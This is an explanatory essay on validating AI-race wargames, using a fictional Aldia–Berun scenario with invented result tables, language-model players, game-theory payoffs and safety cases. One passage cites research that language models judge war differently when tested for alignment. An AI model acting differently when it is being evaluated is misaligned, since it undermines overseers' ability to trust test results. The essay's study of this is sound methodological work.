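The number of versions needed rises quickly with the number of assumptions. A game with seven doubtful assumptions needs eight versions, including the original, to change each one once. Testing every combination of two settings for each assumption takes 2⁷, or 128, versions. Changing one assumption at a time takes fewer versions but can miss assumptions that matter only together. For example, stolen weights might make no difference unless Berun also has enough chips to run them. Designers also need to repeat each version with different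 players, so they can usually test only the one or two assumptions that seem most likely to affect the conclusion.

### An example: can Berun see Aldia's progress?

In the Aldia–Berun briefing, both teams know that Aldia's leading company is nine months ahead. Real governments would have to estimate the lead and could be wrong. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr asks what happens to stability if the United States or China merely thinks its rival is on the verge of superintelligence.

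Suppose the rules also allow sabotage, and Berun attacks Aldia's data centres in most games. The designers want to report that a state losing the race will usually attack, but they suspect the result depends on how accurately Berun can judge Aldia's lead. They write three versions. In the first, Berun's team learns the true lead every turn. In the second, it receives an intelligence estimate that may be wrong by up to six months. In the third, it sees only public product releases.

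Aldia's actual progress, the objectives, the permitted moves and the adjudication rules stay the same. The umpire must not let slip how far ahead Aldia is, and the briefings should be about equally long, so that extra reading isn't the cause of any difference. The designers assign groups to versions at random. Before play, they decide to count any order to sabotage a data centre within the first four turns. With 20 groups per version, two invented sets of results might look like this:

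| What Berun's team knows | Games with sabotage if the finding is robust | Games with sabotage if it is an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| The true lead | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| An uncertain estimate | 13 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Public releases only | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

In the middle column, Berun usually attacks regardless of what it can see, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on the assumption. But the gap of 5 percentage points between the first two versions has a margin of error of about 29 points either way. Twenty groups can rule out only a large effect, and reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 170 groups per version.

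The right-hand column shows an artefact, a result produced by the design of the game. If Berun's information made no difference, a gap as large as 14 against 5 would occur only about once in a hundred experiments. The designers could no longer say that states losing a race usually attack. They could still report the narrower and better finding that Berun usually attacks in this game when it can see Aldia's lead.

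Sabotage might instead become more common when Berun is uncertain, because its players assume the worst. The original game would then have understated the danger. This result would bear on a disagreement in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) over whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid race itself. In a fourth version, Berun's players could receive a false report that Aldia is about to reach AGI. If that report caused as much sabotage as a true one, inspections or better intelligence might prevent some attacks.

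The experiment can't show which version is closest to reality. An intelligence specialist would have to judge how much a state could learn about its rival's AI systems. The experiment also takes a lot of work, since three versions with 20 groups each make 60 games, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran 43 in almost four years.

### Using language models to repeat games

An article in War on the Rocks argues that even a well-funded programme of human games could not run enough experiments to account for every variable. Players bring biases from their backgrounds, their physical and psychological state varies from day to day, and games push them to act more than real officials do. The article suggests using language models to supply the extra runs.

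But Jensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed language models' decisions. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that alignment testing also affects their judgments. Designers who use language models to test the observability assumption should therefore run several wordings of the same version. If rewording changes the rate of sabotage as much as hiding Aldia's progress does, they can't attribute the difference to observability.

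A model may also misunderstand the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play an idealised AI development race between companies. The researchers used 41 short questions to check whether a model could recall the rules, calculate payoffs and work out what would happen next. They reworded some questions and reversed the order of answers in others. They also compared the models' choices with and without a card listing the immediate payoff, progress and risk for each combination of moves. If the card changes a model's choices, the original choices may have reflected poor calculation as well as preferences.

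The same study separates pilots, which are used to look for possible effects, from confirmatory tests, whose plan the researchers fix before they see the results. A result counts as confirmatory only if they also fixed and recorded the exact model, prompts, settings, number of completed races and rules for excluding data. Researchers who run human games could adopt most of these practices with little extra effort.

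Even thousands of well-controlled runs may not reveal how people would behave. According to its title, the study found extreme strategies from the models and more diversity among humans. Another War on the Rocks article calls it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by language models as wargames, because wargaming is a method for studying human thinking under strategic conditions. The objection is right that such games can't support conclusions about people, but model runs can still help designers choose what to test. If hiding Aldia's progress greatly changes the models' behaviour, that assumption is worth testing in some of the scarce games with human players. Hiding it might still affect people even if it has no effect on the models.

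### Separate teams on the same question

Changing one assumption leaves the rest of a team's design in place. A stronger check is to give two teams the same question, such as when a state that is losing the race would attack its rival, and let each build its own scenario and rules. If both teams reach the same answer, the answer is less likely to come from one designer's choices. This at least doubles the cost, and the teams may still share an error if they read the same books, recruit the same players or depend on the same sponsor.

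It helps to choose teams whose leaders disagree, because they would probably make different choices wherever the facts left room for judgement. For example, Perry World House includes a paper by Sarah Kreps on how faster AGI development could make relations between states more stable, while Mazarr favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. The teams need to agree in advance on what counts as an attack, or one may count a cyber intrusion that the other treats as ordinary spying.

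If the teams get different answers, they can run each scenario under the other team's rules to see whether the disagreement comes from the scenarios or the rules. Regional specialists could help resolve differences in the scenarios, and operations researchers could help with the rules.

### Comparison with a formal model

Game theorists study contests by giving each player a list of strategies and a numerical payoff for every combination. They look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An analyst can solve a small model on paper, so this is one of the easiest ways to check a game's incentives.

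For the Aldia–Berun game, an analyst might write down these invented payoffs, with Aldia's first in each pair:

| | Berun cooperates | Berun sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Aldia cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Aldia sabotages | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Aldia gets more from sabotage whether Berun cooperates (5 instead of 3) or sabotages (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for Berun. Both therefore sabotage and get 1 each, although both would get 3 from cooperation. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from the same kind of game between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

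Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs. Each makes the rivalry worse, although repeated play can support cooperation in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs above, a threat to sabotage forever after a single betrayal is enough to sustain cooperation if each state values the next round at least half as much as the present one, since (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The threat would no longer deter betrayal if a breakthrough let the winner escape punishment, and an AI specialist could help judge whether a breakthrough would do that.

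The last extension adds cumulative risks to the model, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and proliferation, which could create conditions for cooperation. To illustrate with the invented payoffs, suppose each state's sabotage adds a risk of disaster that lowers each state's payoff by *c* points on average. If the rival cooperates, sabotage now gives 5 − *c* and cooperation gives 3, so cooperation is better if *c* is above 2. If the rival sabotages, sabotage gives 1 − 2*c* and cooperation gives −*c*, so cooperation is better if *c* is above 1.

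Both states sabotage when *c* is below 1 and cooperate when it is above 2. Between 1 and 2, each does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one sabotages while the other holds back. If the Aldia–Berun game's scoring left out shared disasters, it set *c* to zero, perhaps without its designers noticing, and made sabotage the best strategy.

Agreement between a game and a formal model isn't independent confirmation if the same beliefs shaped both. The payoffs from AGI are also guesses, and a model with two actors leaves out the chip supplier, Aldia's allies and the company that holds the lead. Disagreement can be more useful. If players cooperate when the model predicts sabotage, analysts can check whether the players' reasons show a misunderstanding of the scoring or a concern that the payoffs omit.

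### Signs that an assumption is wrong

Designers can also list their assumptions before play and write down what would show each one to be wrong. Planners call such an observable sign a signpost. For the Aldia–Berun game, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | What could hide or distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Aldia's leading company is nine months ahead | Berun's best system matches Aldia's on unpublished test questions within three months of its release | Aldia may have a better system that it hasn't released |
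| Berun buys most of its advanced chips abroad | Berun's own factories supply over half the chips in its new data centres | Smuggling and secret factories |
| Aldia's newest system can do much of the work of designing its successor | Outside observers find that people still do nearly all of that work | The company decides what observers see |
| Stolen weights save Berun six months | Berun gains less than two months from a comparable foreign system | The theft may never become public |

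A vague sign such as "Berun makes faster progress" would be useless because people could disagree about whether it had appeared. Thresholds make the signs easier to check. *AI 2027* included dates and numbers, which similarly allowed its own team to grade the scenario. Writing the list takes perhaps a day, but someone has to keep checking it and tell the people who used the game when an assumption fails.

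Signposts are much better at testing assumptions about technology than about decisions. The clearest sign that Berun would attack is the attack itself, which comes too late to be of much use as a warning. A failed assumption also doesn't necessarily overturn the game's findings. If Berun sabotaged Aldia equally often whether the lead was three months or nine, an error in the assumed lead would have little effect on what the game found about sabotage.

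### Rating the finished game

Readers of a game report need a way to judge the combined evidence from these checks. The SAS-139 report covers two frameworks for rating a finished game: an evidence framework from the UK's defence science laboratory (Dstl) and an Australian confidence model. The UK's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub has a method for analytical games that runs from defining the question to reporting the results. It includes a "Wargaming Evidence Framework Approach", which analysts use to assess what quality, validity and confidence a game requires. The hub also tells analysts to look for bias by reviewing how diverse and credible the scenarios are.

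Setting the required level before play is useful because a sponsor who likes the results may be tempted to lower the standard afterwards. But a rating can't supply missing evidence. The Aldia–Berun game could have excellent notes and well-chosen players but rely on a rule about stolen weights that nobody can test. A single overall rating would hide that weakness, so designers should publish separate ratings for the record of play and for the assumptions.

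The field has no common standard for such ratings. In *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames*, Wilden, Nasim and colleagues searched the Scopus database of academic publications in early 2022 and found 53 documents. They kept 14, nine of them from the United States. They found no universal method of analysis or benchmarking, which makes it hard to reproduce results or compare games. Many of the papers called for more data or further research.

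The review probably understates how much people have written about validation. Its search required "wargame" or a variant and a term such as "capability", "maturity" or "adjudication", but "validation" was not one of the search terms. It also excluded anything published before 2012, including the infantry experiment by Goerger and colleagues. The search returned irrelevant results too, such as a study of sports gloves. Wilden and colleagues report excluding 15 documents and then 23 more, which would leave 15, not 14. These problems make the review a weaker measure of the literature's size, but the lack of a common method fits the wargamers' own complaints.

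### Safety cases for games that use language models

In *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025), Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames. They argue that language models are rapidly approaching human experts in strategic planning and will one day surpass them. They want more research on safety and on how to interpret and explain the models' behaviour, because the models could influence large decisions. They see a particular need for this research in open-ended games, where players describe their moves in ordinary language. In 2026, Matlin took the stricter position that no wargame using language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case.

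A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Suppose a language model plays Berun, and Aldia's security minister wants to use the results to decide how to protect data centres. The designers would state that use in the safety case and defend the claims it depends on. They might have to show that the model understood the rules, that rewording the prompt did not reverse the result, and that Berun specialists had examined its moves. To check those claims, an auditor would need the prompts, settings and full logs, including logs of runs the designers left out of their report.

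For exploratory games, this can be more work than the use justifies. If a language model suggests that Berun might bribe a chip inspector, officials can investigate the idea without trusting the model. Human games also have serious faults, such as umpires who decide the outcome and players who know little about the country they represent. Few people demand a safety case for them. But a language model that plays an adversary fluently and can produce hundreds of games may give officials more confidence than the evidence supports.

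"Inform policy" is also broad enough to cover both a list of questions for a meeting and a decision to attack another country's data centres. Matlin's rule makes most sense when someone uses a game to support a claim about what a state will probably do, or to choose between expensive or dangerous measures. For a game that only generates ideas, a clear label and a complete log are probably enough, provided that nobody later cites the number of runs as evidence of how likely an outcome is. A team that later wants to make a stronger claim would have to prepare the safety case then, which may be impossible if the language model's supplier has withdrawn the version used in the game.
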